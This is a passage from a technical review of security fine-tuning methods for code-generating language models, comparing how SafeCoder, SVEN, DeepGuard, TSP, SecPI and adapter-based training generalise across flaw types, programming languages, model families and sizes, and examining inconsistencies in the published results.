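| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 67.4% | +9.7 | +26.5 |

SafeCoder's average gain was 25 points on trained flaws and less than 2 on held-out ones. Mistral gained more on the held-out flaws, but its gain equals about one and a half of the 15 tasks switching from always insecure to always secure. He and colleagues concluded that SafeCoder does not generalise strongly across flaw types (CWEs).

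This is good evidence of memorising, because several of the held-out tasks call for the same principle as the training data: keeping untrusted text out of commands. SafeCoder's training pairs include SQL injection, command injection and cross-site scripting. The held-out tasks include an XPath query, writing outside data to a log, and running code that depends on outside data. A model that had learned the principle should have improved on these. However, He et al. published only the averages for this test, so losses on other tasks could hide an improvement on the injection tasks.

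SafeCoder's result looks much worse than SVEN's partly because SafeCoder was tested on a harder selection of flaws. The held-out tasks came from SVEN's evaluation, but SafeCoder's larger training set already covered many of the flaws on which SVEN had shown transfer, including buffer errors, deserialisation, weak cryptography and XML parsing, so those could no longer count as held out. The remaining flaws were mostly ones on which SVEN had not clearly helped either. Wang, Das and colleagues found the same weakness in both methods on newer models.

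### The same flaw in another language

The SafeCoder results also contain a test of transfer between languages, although He and colleagues did not present it as one. They trained one version of StarCoder-1B without the mined data, so the only pairs in its training were SVEN's, which are in Python, C and C++. Twelve of their test tasks involve the same types of flaw in four other languages.

The table gives secure rates for those 12 tasks after ordinary tuning and then after adding SVEN's pairs. A dash means there was no task.

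| Flaw | JavaScript | Ruby | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | – |
| Command injection | 0% → 5% | 0% → 96% | – | – |
| Cross-site scripting | 0% → 1% | 100% → 100% | 16% → 92% | 0% → 58% |
| SQL injection | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | – | 81% → 100% |

The average rose from 33% to 63%. On the 30 new tasks about flaws that were not in SVEN's data, it rose only from 67% to 68%. Three of those tasks improved by 19 to 27 points, including one on CWE-119, the parent category of two flaws in the training data, but a fall of about 32 points on another task offset nearly half of their combined gain. So for this model, defences transferred much better to another language than to other flaws.

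The gains in other languages were close to all or nothing. Path traversal training carried over completely to JavaScript but not at all to Ruby or Java, whereas command injection training carried over to Ruby but hardly to JavaScript. The training seems to have changed the code only where the model already linked the defence in one language to a similar one in another. If the model had learned a language-independent principle, the gains should have been more even.

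Some of the switches could also be due to chance in a single training run. Ordinary instruction tuning, with no security examples, lowered the secure rate on one unrelated JavaScript task from 99% to 14%. But the code did not become less secure on any of the 12 tasks, and chance would normally produce changes in both directions.

### DeepGuard: reading and steering the model

DeepGuard, the method in Huang and colleagues' paper, is based on the observation that a model may represent a flaw internally without using that information when it generates code. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and only the last one produces the next-token probabilities. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's internal values to recognise vulnerable code. In four of the five models they tested, the classifier's confidence was higher at an earlier layer than at the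 last one.

DeepGuard therefore adds a small network, the analyser, that reads the top four layers together and gives each token a security score. Training uses SVEN's 803 pairs and a LoRA adapter. It pushes the secure program's average score above the vulnerable one's, while two other losses preserve the model's ability to write code. The choice of layers only loosely fits the observation, since the classifier's confidence peaked about a third of the way through three of the models, far below the top four.

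When the model writes code, DeepGuard also adjusts its choice of tokens. During training, it keeps a tally for every token, which goes up when the token appears in secure programs and down when it appears in vulnerable ones. It scales the tallies to lie between −1 and 1 and applies them like this:

```
strength  = 1 − (analyser's average score for the prompt)
new score = model's score for the token + strength · tally
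```

At full strength, this changes the odds between a token with a tally of 1 and one with a tally of −1 by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. The adjustment stays the same for the whole answer.

The held-out test has 12 tasks covering four CWEs, with three tasks on CWE-119. Huang and colleagues report that the secure share of working code stayed high for all five models, while SVEN's share dropped further on some of them. They give these results only as a chart and don't report the share of all generated programs that were both working and secure, so a model could have scored well while writing fewer working programs.

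An experiment on flaws seen in training suggests that DeepGuard's gains depend on its token adjustment. Seed-Coder-8B, a code model from 2025, had a joint rate of 61.8% before training and 80.7% with DeepGuard. When Huang and colleagues switched off the token adjustment but kept the trained weights, the rate was 61.5%.

If this is also true of held-out flaws, DeepGuard transfers because some tokens are risky in many situations. In a command injection task, for example, it lowers the probability of the `f` that opens a formatted string in Python, a common way to put user input into a command. This would also help with other kinds of injection, even if the model could not detect them. But most formatted strings are harmless, and the adjustment lowered Seed-Coder's score on HumanEval's ordinary problems by 7.5 points. DeepGuard's held-out result is therefore useful in practice but weak evidence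 that the model has learned a general principle.

### TSP and the conflicting counts

Chen and colleagues report that TSP, which trains a model to prefer secure code over its own continuations from risky points, generalises to new flaws and languages. They trained three models on C and C++ functions covering 110 CWEs and tested them on 40 others. A language model counted the flaws in the answers:

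| Model | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Self-play on whole answers | TSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64 | 50 | 42 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 | 58 | 41 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 37 | 56 | 46 | 32 |

CodeLlama produced 34 flaws across 27 files after TSP, compared with 50 flaws across 44 files after supervised fine-tuning. The paper's text instead compares 27 vulnerabilities with 50, but 27 is the number of files with at least one flaw.

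The two headline percentages also use different baselines. The 32% reduction in the introduction matches CodeLlama's result of 34 flaws, compared with 50 after supervised fine-tuning. The 24.5% in the abstract is close to the average reduction relative to the original models. CodeLlama accounts for most of that average, with a 47% reduction. The Qwen models improved by about 13% each, a difference of four or five flaws out of about 30, which could easily be chance.

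Supervised fine-tuning made both Qwen models worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with the models memorising particular repairs instead of learning from them. An equally plausible explanation is that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B started to write more complete programs, which have more places for a flaw, since the same fine-tuning raised its HumanEval score from 51.6% to 73.3%. TSP raised the score only to 55.0%. Without functional tests, we can't tell from a count of flaws whether TSP's programs are safer or just do less.

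It is also unclear what the 40 flaws were. Chen and colleagues describe them in one passage as types from DiverseVul, the source of the training data, that do not appear in training, and in another as the 40 types in CodeQL's standard benchmark, without explaining how they removed overlaps. They don't mention keeping related CWEs apart in either passage, and with 110 types in the training data, many of the 40 are probably closely related to one of them.

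In the language test, the models trained on C and C++ wrote Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby. According to the paper's table, TSP cut the number of flaws from 106 to 57 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 93 to 41 for the 3B model. If correct, these reductions are impressive and much larger than those for new flaws. But the table's CodeLlama counts duplicate the paper's C and C++ results, so the table is a poor basis for claims about transfer between languages until Chen and colleagues explain or correct the duplication.

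### SecPI: from Python to other languages

SecPI, which trains a model to reason about possible flaws before it writes code, uses only Python problems, so the C, C++, JavaScript and Go tasks in CWEval test transfer between languages. These are the gains in percentage points on those tasks:

| Model | Joint rate | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | +14.0 | +31.0 |
| Qwen 32B-D | +5.3 | +19.2 |
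| Qwen 14B-D | +6.1 | +23.7 |
| Llama 70B-D | +4.5 | +18.5 |

All four models improved on a joint measure that uses tests that run the code. This is the best evidence so far that security training can carry over to other languages. Comparing these gains with those on the whole benchmark implies that the joint rate on the Python tasks rose by very roughly 13 to 24 points. QwQ improved by about the same amount in every language, but transfer was incomplete for the other three models, which improved at least twice as much in Python as in the other languages.

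These gains are unlikely to come from memorised Python repairs, since most of those would not be valid code in C or Go. SecPI trains models to reason mainly in English, and this reasoning applies to any programming language. A model that checks whether a user controls a file name can then use what it learned about C or Go in pretraining.

### SecPI: between injection and memory safety

Wang, Mündler and colleagues also trained QwQ on problems from only one of their two groups of flaws and tested it on the other. The published table can't be right as printed. For training on injection flaws and testing on memory safety, it lists a joint rate of 73.3% and a secure share of working code of 51.3%, but the joint rate can't exceed that share.

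The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the totals between the rows but left the gains in the right place. In the paper's abstract, the gain in secure, working code is 9.9 points, which is close to the table's 8.9-point gain in the joint rate and far from its 26.0-point gain in the secure share. If the row labels were swapped instead, only about 40% of QwQ's programs would have worked before training and 70% afterwards. That is implausible, because about 84% of the untrained model's programs worked on the full benchmark, and training lowered that figure.

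With the totals swapped back, subtracting the gains gives the rates before training:

| Trained on → tested on | Joint rate | Secure share of working code | Working rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection → memory safety | 42.4% → 51.3% | 47.3% → 73.3% | 90% → 70% |
| Memory safety → injection | 44.0% → 68.8% | 50.0% → 89.3% | 88% → 77% |

The joint rate rose in both directions even though fewer programs worked. On the memory-safety tasks, the share of working programs fell by about 20 points, which offset much of the benefit.

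A memorised pattern can't explain these gains, because escaping a user's name has almost no code in common with checking the size of a buffer. The principle about untrusted text doesn't obviously cover buffer sizes either. The habit of checking is the best explanation. Even SecPI training on problems judged irrelevant to security raised QwQ's joint rate on the full benchmark by 7.6 points, nearly as much as the 8.9-point gain here. QwQ may therefore have learned nothing from the injection problems that helps with memory safety, except to look for flaws.

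The training data support the same conclusion. Python manages memory automatically, so Python problems in the memory-safety group are unlikely to involve writing past the end of a buffer. The most common flaw from that group in the full dataset is allocating too much memory. Such problems would teach a model very little about escaping HTML, yet this direction produced the larger gain.

The groups are not perfectly separated. The injection group includes CWE-676, the use of dangerous functions, whose best-known examples in C are functions that can overflow buffers. A bigger concern is that the teacher model's reasoning, which is part of the training data, lists possible CWEs for each problem, so its answer to an injection problem could name a memory flaw. Wang, Mündler and colleagues describe filtering the problems by their labels, but they don't describe filtering the reasoning. Removing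 the examples that mention flaws from the other group would show how much of the gain depends on these hints.

SecureVibe's gains on flaws absent from its training data fit the same explanation. Like SecPI, it trains the model on a procedure as well as the resulting code, and the model can apply that procedure to new flaws.

### A parallel result in flaw detection

*The Semantic Trap* (2026) examines a similar question for models that detect flaws in existing code, not for models that write code. The concern is that a fine-tuned detector may learn which kinds of function tend to be vulnerable, such as those that parse files, instead of what makes a particular function vulnerable. Such a detector can score well when the secure examples do unrelated jobs, but it cannot tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version, because both do the same job.

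The fine-tuned detectors in the study had difficulty telling vulnerable functions from their repaired versions, and became less reliable after small edits that left the code's behaviour unchanged. This makes memorising a realistic worry for code security in general, but the result does not directly apply to SVEN or SafeCoder. Both methods train on a vulnerable program and its repair together and concentrate on the tokens that differ, so a model can't reduce the loss just by recognising what the function is for. A generator could still learn a different shortcut, such as inserting a particular call whenever code uses a database.

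### Rewording the request

He and Vechev made small changes to the comments, surrounding code and other details of one SQL injection task, which asks for code that unsubscribes an email address from a database. CodeGen's secure rate varied with these changes. With SVEN's secure prefix, the rate was 100% for every version, and with the vulnerable prefix it was never above 1.6%.

The prefix therefore influences the output much more than the wording does, at least on this task. But about a quarter of SVEN's training programs involve SQL injection, more than any other flaw, and all of those are in Python. A model would score perfectly here whether it had memorised the training examples or understood the flaw. A rewording test on a held-out flaw would have been more informative.

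The test also measured only security. SVEN wrote the useless `SELECT ?` query on a later version of this task, in CodeGuard+. A model that writes a placeholder regardless of the request will look perfectly robust to rewording, even if its query does nothing.

Tessa and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in January 2026. They paraphrased requests, reversed the security hints in them and altered the surrounding context, then tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, which rewrites prompts, on the modified prompts. Only 3% to 17% of the resulting programs were both secure and working. Programmers might make some of these changes by accident, so such failures could occur without an attacker.

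The two studies' results are compatible because their tests differed. He and Vechev used one well-covered task and counted secure programs, while Tessa and colleagues used a range of Python tasks and also required the programs to work. SVEN could therefore write a placeholder in every version of the database task and still fail most of the broader test.

The low rates also don't prove that rewording the prompts undid the training. The released SafeCoder model already failed nearly all of these tests with its official prompt templates, so its score could hardly fall further, and there is no result for the original CodeLlama to compare it with.

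To find out whether a security gain holds when requests are reworded, researchers would need to give every version of each request to both the original and the tuned model and compare their joint rates. If both rates fell by the same amount, the new wording would have made the task harder without affecting the gain. If only the tuned model's rate fell, the gain would have depended on the original wording.

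## Repeating the training on other model families and sizes

A team that has made one model more secure and later switches to another has to train again, and the same data and method may not work as well the second time. Most developers of security training report results for several models, but those models tend to differ in many ways at once. A small Llama and a large Qwen, for example, differ in family and size. They probably also write different amounts of insecure code before training, and the developers may have trained them with different settings. Any of these differences could affect how much the training improves security.

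### Seven adapters on eight models

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained seven kinds of adapter on each of eight code models with 1 to 16 billion parameters. Five belong to Salesforce's CodeGen family: CodeGen 6B, CodeGen2 in three sizes, and CodeGen2.5 7B. The other three are CodeLlama 7B, CrystalCoder 7B and CodeT5+ 6B.

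The training data came from Py150k, a collection of 150,000 Python files from GitHub. The team dropped files that were very short, very long or impossible to parse, then ran the static analysers Bandit, Semgrep and Snyk on the rest. They fixed some of the flagged files automatically, and three security experts reviewed the remaining 17,907 in three weeks. That is about 400 files per expert per working day, so the checks must have been quick. The final set has 140,668 files, which is exactly the number left after the first filters, even though the team says it also removed duplicates.

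| Adapter | What training adds to the fixed model |
|---|---|
| Prompt-tuning | Learned vectors placed before the request, at the model's input only |
| P-tuning | Learned input vectors that a small extra network adjusts |
| Prefix-tuning | Learned vectors at every layer |
| SVEN | A prefix trained with SVEN's security losses |
| LoRA | The product of two thin matrices, added to a weight matrix |
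| QLoRA | LoRA on a model whose own weights are compressed to 4 bits each |
| IA3 | Learned numbers that scale some of the model's internal values up or down |

Prompt-tuning adds very few parameters. If a model's vectors have 4,096 numbers each, ten learned vectors add 40,960, fewer than a typical LoRA adapter adds to one weight matrix. All the adapters except SVEN were trained by ordinary next-token prediction on the secure code, without vulnerable examples or masks.

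The test had 81 Python prompts covering 13 CWEs. Each model answered every prompt at six sampling settings, giving 486 programs per adapter. The table shows the share of all programs that compiled and had no flaw the analysers could find.

| Model | Untrained | Prompt-tuning | Change in points, prompt-tuning | Change in points, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen2 1B | 53.5% | 60.7% | +7.2 | −9.1 |
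| CodeGen2 7B | 50.6% | 63.8% | +13.2 | +4.5 |
| CodeGen2 16B | 67.3% | 80.9% | +13.6 | +7.2 |
| CodeGen 6B | 33.1% | 47.1% | +14.0 | +4.9 |
| CodeGen2.5 7B | 58.0% | 74.7% | +16.7 | +7.0 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 55.1% | 71.8% | +16.7 | +10.5 |
| CrystalCoder 7B | 45.9% | 60.9% | +15.0 | +6.8 |
| CodeT5+ 6B | 45.9% | 58.2% | +12.3 | +8.8 |

Prompt-tuning improved all eight models and was the best adapter for seven of them. On CrystalCoder, prefix-tuning beat it by three programs. Some other adapters were much less reliable. QLoRA lowered the rate for five models, and IA3 lowered it for six.

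LoRA mostly made the smallest model worse at writing code that compiles. The share of its programs that compiled fell from 60% to 50%, which lowered the share that compiled and had no flaw from 53.5% to 44.4%. Among the programs that compiled, the share without a flaw barely changed.

Better programming also accounts for part of the gains. Prompt-tuning raised the share of CodeGen2 16B's programs that compiled from 87% to 95%. That would have added 6.7 points, half of the model's gain, even if the compiled programs had been no more secure. Training on any tidy Python might have done the same, but Lee and colleagues did not train a control model on the uncleaned files.

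The 1B model gained the least, but it had little room to improve on security. Before training, 260 of its 290 programs that compiled already passed the analysers' checks, perhaps because such a small model writes simple code. Most of its failures were programs that did not compile.

The differences between the other models are too small to interpret. With 486 programs before training and 486 after, each gain has a standard error of about 3 points, or more because the programs come from only 81 prompts. The gains for the 6B and 7B models range from 12.3 to 16.7 points, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Even the gap between the 1B model and the larger models in its family is inconclusive.

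### The effect of temperature

The six sampling settings were temperatures from 0 to 1. A model always picks the most probable token at temperature 0 and draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities at temperature 1. If the next token in `find_user` has a 60% chance of being a quotation mark, which leads to the vulnerable query, and a 30% chance of being a question mark, which leads to the secure one, the model always writes the vulnerable query at temperature 0 but writes the secure one about three times in ten at temperature 1.

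At temperature 0, prompt-tuning made six of the eight models worse:

| Model | Change in points at temperature 0 | At 0.2 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen2 1B | −12.3 | −6.2 | +9.9 |
| CodeGen2 7B | 0 | +6.2 | +22.2 |
| CodeGen2 16B | +11.1 | +8.6 | +7.5 |
| CodeGen 6B | −7.4 | +2.5 | +25.9 |
| CodeGen2.5 7B | −7.4 | +1.2 | +9.9 |
| CodeLlama 7B | −4.9 | +3.7 | +7.4 |
| CrystalCoder 7B | −3.7 | +2.5 | +19.8 |
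| CodeT5+ 6B | −2.5 | +3.7 | +18.5 |

The effect of size also depends on the temperature. In the CodeGen2 family, the gain rises steadily with size at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 the middle model gains most and the largest gains least. A study that used only one temperature could therefore conclude that the largest model benefits either the most or the least.

Raising the temperature alone made a bigger difference than any adapter. The untrained CodeGen2 16B rose from 35.8% at temperature 0 to 80.2% at temperature 1. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model sampling more widely, which sometimes produces secure patterns that are rare in its training data. Secure function calls seen in under 5% of the training data made up 12.4% of all secure function calls at temperature 0 and 28.7% at temperature 1.

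Variety probably can't explain the whole effect. Suppose each program's security depends on one choice between a safe and an unsafe option. When the model picks the unsafe option at temperature 0, the safe one has a probability below one half, so fewer than half of those programs would be safe at temperature 1. This would limit CodeGen2 16B to about 68%, well short of 80%. Another possible cause is that small models often repeat themselves at temperature 0 and produce broken programs, although the team reports that the effect remained after they controlled for compilation.

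The paper's headline figure of about 203,700 fewer vulnerable programs per million is also based on results at different temperatures. It is the 20.4-point difference between the tuned CodeGen2 16B at temperature 1 and the untuned model over all temperatures. With both at temperature 1, the difference is 7.5 points.

### Two sets of results that disagree

According to the paper, the main results combine programs from all six temperatures, so they should equal the average of the separate results. They don't:

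| Model | Prompt-tuning gain, main results | Gain when the six temperatures are averaged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen2 1B | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| CodeGen2 7B | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| CodeGen2 16B | 13.6 | 9.1 |
| CodeGen 6B | 14.0 | 8.6 |
| CodeGen2.5 7B | 16.7 | 8.2 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 16.7 | 4.9 |
| CrystalCoder 7B | 15.0 | 10.7 |
| CodeT5+ 6B | 12.3 | 10.9 |

The average gain falls from 13.6 points in the main results to 8.4 in the averaged results. CodeLlama drops from joint first to seventh in the ranking by gain, while CodeGen2 7B rises from sixth to first. The tuned CodeGen2 16B's score falls from 80.9% to 71.4%, a difference of about 46 programs. Separate runs would differ a little by chance, but not this much. Until the team explains the discrepancy, the study supports the claim that prompt-tuning usually helps, but not a ranking of the models by how much they gain.

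The team used Bandit and Snyk both to help clean the training data and to evaluate the output, so the models may partly have learned to write code that those tools don't flag. The team also ran no functional tests on the security tasks. Prompt-tuning raised every model's HumanEval score by 0.4 to 2.8 points, but HumanEval contains different tasks. The closest the team came to testing security and functionality together was a manual check of 200 programs generated at temperature 1, of which 94.5% "preserved intended functionality". That share is surprisingly high for models that solve only 10% to 35% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, so the reviewers may have accepted programs that would fail a test.

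All eight models are also old, dating from 2022 or 2023. The team left out Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, partly because the adapter software did not support them well. Current models make fewer of the simple mistakes that this kind of training corrects.

### Flaws that training did not remove

Prompt-tuning and prefix-tuning cut command injection and SQL injection by about 92%, but hardly reduced path traversal or hard-coded passwords. Lee and colleagues illustrate both of these flaws with a file-download web page that joins a folder name to whatever path the user supplies and checks the user's password against one written in the code. They argue that these flaws have no fixed pattern to learn, since paths and passwords vary between programs and the right defence depends on the application.

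That is plausible for passwords. To remove one from the code, the model has to invent somewhere else to store it, which the prompt may not mention. Path traversal is a less convincing example, because SafeCoder's training made StarCoder-1B write secure code in almost every attempt at some path traversal tasks. SafeCoder concentrates on the tokens that a repair changes, whereas Lee and colleagues trained on whole files, where the few lines that check a path contribute little to the loss. The flaw may have persisted because of their training method rather than a limit of fine-tuning in general.

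They also repeated the training in Java, with CodeLlama and a different set of about 187,000 examples. Prompt-tuning was again the best adapter, but the gain was only 4.8 points, from 51.9% to 56.6%. The Java prompts cover general programming, so they may have given the model fewer chances to make a security mistake.

### Two families, each at two sizes

In *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a design better suited to separating the effects of model family and size. They trained a larger and a smaller model from each of two families on the same 33,975 C programs, which they had repaired automatically with hand-written rules. Each model then wrote one program for each of 68 prompts. The table shows how many of each model's programs compiled and passed CodeQL.

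| Model | Untrained | Prompt-tuning | Prefix-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 6B | 10 | 27 | 18 |
| CodeGen 16B | 22 | 25 | 21 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 20 | 36 | 36 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 19 | 26 | 43 |

Whether the smaller or larger model gained more depended on the adapter. The smaller model gained more in both families with prompt-tuning, but the larger StarCoder2 gained more than the smaller one with prefix-tuning. Prompt-tuning was better for both CodeGen models, while prefix-tuning was clearly better for StarCoder2 7B. Lee and colleagues' preference for prompt-tuning may therefore not extend beyond the models they tested.

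CodeGen 16B's small gain doesn't establish a limit on training large models, because the model started well ahead of the 6B version. Before training, it wrote twice as many secure programs as the 6B model, and 57% of its programs compiled, against 31%. The smaller model caught up partly because training raised the share of its programs that compiled to 56%. Chae and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have needed more data or different settings. With 68 programs per model, each gain has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so only the largest differences in the table are meaningful.

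### Fine-tuning GPT-4.1, Gemini and o4-mini

Most studies of security training use small open-weight models. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned three closed models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini) through their developers' cloud services. They also fine-tuned DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B, an open-weight reasoning model. They tested GPT-5 with prompting only, because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for it as of November 2026.

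The tuned models complete a partly written program, such as a web page that greets a user by name. They are not given an insecure program to repair, although the title refers to fixing code. The team used ten such scenarios, each built around one kind of flaw, in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. They trained each model separately for each language on 54 secure examples, then had it complete every scenario ten times. They checked the results with CodeQL, and with a custom script for some flaws in Go. A newer model, GPT-6 Sol, wrote the functional tests.

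The table averages the results over the four languages. Severity weights each flaw by how dangerous it typically is.

| Model | Passes over the training data | Fall in number of flawed programs | Fall in total severity | Change in share of functional tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 65.8% | 80.5% | −8.8 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30 | 63.0% | 80.8% | −10.4 points |
| o4-mini | about 2 | 62.8% | 75.5% | −1.9 points |
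| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 5 | 67.8% | 82.8% | −0.3 points |

The security gains were very similar for models from three developers. They varied much more by programming language than by model. The number of flawed programs fell by 87% in Go and 80% in Python, but only 51% in JavaScript and 41% in Java. Prompting also produced more varied results than training. When the team asked each of the four models to write its own security instructions, the number of flawed programs fell by between 40% and 54%.

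The most likely reason for the similarity is that the models had seen the answers in training. The training examples are secure completions of the same ten scenarios that the test uses, about five for each, and any capable model can learn ten answers. The team acknowledges the overlap and tried three new scenarios covering flaws from the training set, with mixed results. In Python, severity fell more for GPT-4.1 on the new scenarios than on the original ones (83% against 74%), but in Java it fell less for DeepSeek (61% against 79%). Three scenarios are too few to show how much of the gain carries over to unfamiliar scenarios.

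The training setup also helped make the models' results more similar. Five passes over the data worked poorly for Gemini, so the team gave it 30 to bring it in line with the other models. This makes sense for a practitioner who wants the best result from each model, but it hides any difference in how easily the models learn. OpenAI also does not disclose how its service trains GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

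The models differed more in how the training affected their functional test results. GPT-4.1 and Gemini passed considerably fewer tests afterwards, while the two reasoning models lost little on average. The losses were largest in Go, where security also improved most, and Gemini's pass rate there fell from 96% to 72%. Some of those programs may have become secure by leaving out functionality. In Java, where security improved least, three of the four models passed more tests than before. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues report security and test results separately, so the share of programs that are secure and also pass the tests could have risen by much less than the security rate.

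### The same model from two starting points

A model family can include both pretrained models and instruction-tuned versions of them, which may respond differently to further training. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, a master's thesis at York University, Sivapiran (2026) compared five pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, training all of them with supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. One set of training data rewarded working code, and another rewarded qualities such as readability, which a language model scored out of ten. Sivapiran did not measure how this training affected security, and the security gains reported in the thesis come from a separate experiment with prompts.

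These are the results before and after training with DPO:

| Model | HumanEval, pretrained | HumanEval, assistant | Quality, pretrained | Quality, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37.2% → 53.0% | 61.0% → 56.1% | 0.03 → 0.03 | 5.42 → 6.53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 72.0% → 73.8% | 85.4% → 85.4% | 1.27 → 1.42 | 7.59 → 7.58 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 3.0% → 1.8% | 39.0% → 37.2% | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
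| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 33.5% → 34.1% | 66.5% → 66.5% | 0.19 → 0.18 | 3.35 → 3.32 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 46.3% → 43.9% | 72.0% → 73.2% | 1.15 → 1.36 | 6.19 → 6.20 |

Testing only one version of a model can give a false picture of how its family responds, as it would have for Llama 3. The pretrained model's HumanEval score rose by almost 16 points, while the assistant's fell by 5, although both have the same architecture and size. For code quality, the assistant improved and the pretrained model stayed near zero.

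Sivapiran concludes that some models, particularly CodeLlama, are fundamentally incompatible with this training, but a problem with the test seems more likely. The pretrained CodeLlama solved 3.0% of HumanEval problems in Sivapiran's tests, compared with 28.6% in SafeCoder's and 35.1% in Lee and colleagues'. A prompt format that doesn't suit the model could produce such a low score and make its gains and losses after training meaningless. The thesis also describes CodeLlama's best quality gain as 75%, which is a rise from 0.48 to 0.84 on a ten-point scale.

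Each model learned from preference pairs it had generated itself, so the training data also differed between families. A model's own pairs probably suit it better than another model's would, but a family might have gained more because its pairs were better.

### How much depends on starting security

A model that already writes secure code has less to gain from the training. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that compact models were usually less secure than the largest model of the same family, with exceptions such as Gemini 3.7 Flash. So if a small model gains more than a large one, that may be because it started out less secure, not because it is smaller.

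SafeCoder's results fit this explanation well. All six models that He and colleagues trained ended near 90%, so those that started lower generally gained more. Dividing each gain by the share of programs that were insecure before security training gives the share of failures removed. By this measure the six models are nearly alike:

| Study and measure | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
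|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder, secure rate, six models | 21–30 | 70–79% |
| SecPI, joint rate on CWEval, four models | 7–14 | 11–27% |
| Lee and colleagues, prompt-tuning, main results, eight models | 7–17 | 15–42% |
| The same, with the six temperatures averaged | 1–14 | 2–27% |

The studies used different tasks and standards, so the ranges are best compared within a row. SafeCoder's results may be similar across families because its tests cover flaws from the training data, so any model that learns the listed defences will reach a similar level. This is a simpler explanation than the method suiting every family. A test that also requires working code is harder to pass, and in the Secure-Instruct study only CodeLlama and Mistral clearly improved on such a test.

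In SecPI, QwQ 32B had the highest joint rate on CWEval before training and still gained the most, so weaker models do not always gain more.

QwQ and Qwen 32B-D are especially useful to compare because both come from the same Qwen model, so they match in size and family, and their joint rates before security training were almost equal. Wang, Mündler and colleagues trained both on the same security data, yet QwQ gained almost twice as much. The two still differ in how they became reasoning models. DeepSeek trained Qwen 32B-D on the output of R1, whereas QwQ went through Alibaba's own training. R1 also wrote SecPI's training examples, so Qwen 32B-D may have had less to learn from them. That is a guess, and with one training run per model, the difference could be chance. But the three models that DeepSeek had prepared made similar gains, even though they range from 14 to 70 billion parameters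 and come from two families.

### Evidence that family matters more than size

The clearest sign of a family effect comes from the experiment in which Wang, Das and colleagues trained one copy of each of six models to write secure code and another to write vulnerable code. The models come from three families, with two sizes from each. The table shows the cosine similarity between the directions in which the two copies' weights moved. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

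| Family and sizes | Ordinary fine-tuning | LPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3B and 7B | 0.58, 0.58 | −0.52, −0.52 |
| DeepSeek, 1.3B and 6.7B | 0.77, 0.77 | −0.72, −0.73 |
| StarCoder2, 3B and 7B | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.03, −0.03 |

The two sizes in each family gave almost the same result, even for DeepSeek, where one model is five times as large as the other. Results differed widely between families. With LPO, learning secure code and learning vulnerable code changed the DeepSeek models in nearly opposite ways, but changed the StarCoder2 models in unrelated ways. Something the models in a family share, perhaps their pretraining data or tokenizer, affects how they learn from security pairs.

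A difference in the weights doesn't prove a difference in security, though. Wang, Das and colleagues' full method raised the joint rate on CodeGuard+ by 2.1 to 36.0 points, a much wider range than in the other studies. Differences in the starting models' programming ability could explain part of that range.

The ranking of training methods seems to vary less between models than the size of the gain does. Saqib and colleagues found that LPO beat the other fine-tuning methods in 15 of 16 combinations of model and security benchmark. Wang, Das and colleagues' method came first on five of their six models. The developers of the winning methods produced these rankings, and they may have tuned their own methods more carefully than the alternatives.

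### Designs that can separate the causes

To separate the effect of model family from that of size, a team needs several sizes from each of several families, all fine-tuned on the same data. Chae and colleagues used this design, as did Wang, Das and colleagues. Three sizes per family would be better than two, which can show a difference but not a trend. Lee and colleagues used three sizes of CodeGen2 but only one size from each family outside CodeGen, so their study can't show whether size has the same effect in those families. The team would also need to check whether models of different sizes in a family had different amounts of pretraining.

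Starting security is harder to hold constant, because nobody can choose how secure a model is before training. The team could compare models on tasks that all of them originally failed, but it would have to select those tasks using one set of answers and measure the starting rate on a fresh set. Otherwise, some tasks would qualify only because of an unlucky first answer, and the model would appear to improve on them even without training. It would also help to report the starting rate, the final rate and the share of failures removed, since the models may rank differently by points gained than by share of failures removed.

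The team can measure the effect of earlier training by fine-tuning both the pretrained model and the assistant model of the same family and size, as Sivapiran did. QwQ and Qwen 32B-D allow a similar comparison between two reasoning models. Repeating that comparison with examples from a teacher other than R1 would test whether Qwen 32B-D gained less because it had already learned from R1.

Two sets of runs are needed to separate the effect of the training settings from that of the model family. In the first, the team trains every model with the same learning rate, number of passes and adapter, to see whether the recipe works unchanged. In the second, it searches for good settings for each model, using the same number of trials for each and tasks that are not in the final test. If a family does badly in the first set but catches up in the second, as Gemini did with more passes over the data,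 the first settings caused the poor result. Both sets need repeated runs with different random seeds.

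## Reusing data or learned parameters from another model

A team that switches to a new model can reuse its old training examples, because they are text that can be used to train any model. Trained parameters, such as a LoRA adapter, are much harder to reuse. The team could also skip training and add security guidance to each prompt, which works with any model but makes every request cost more.

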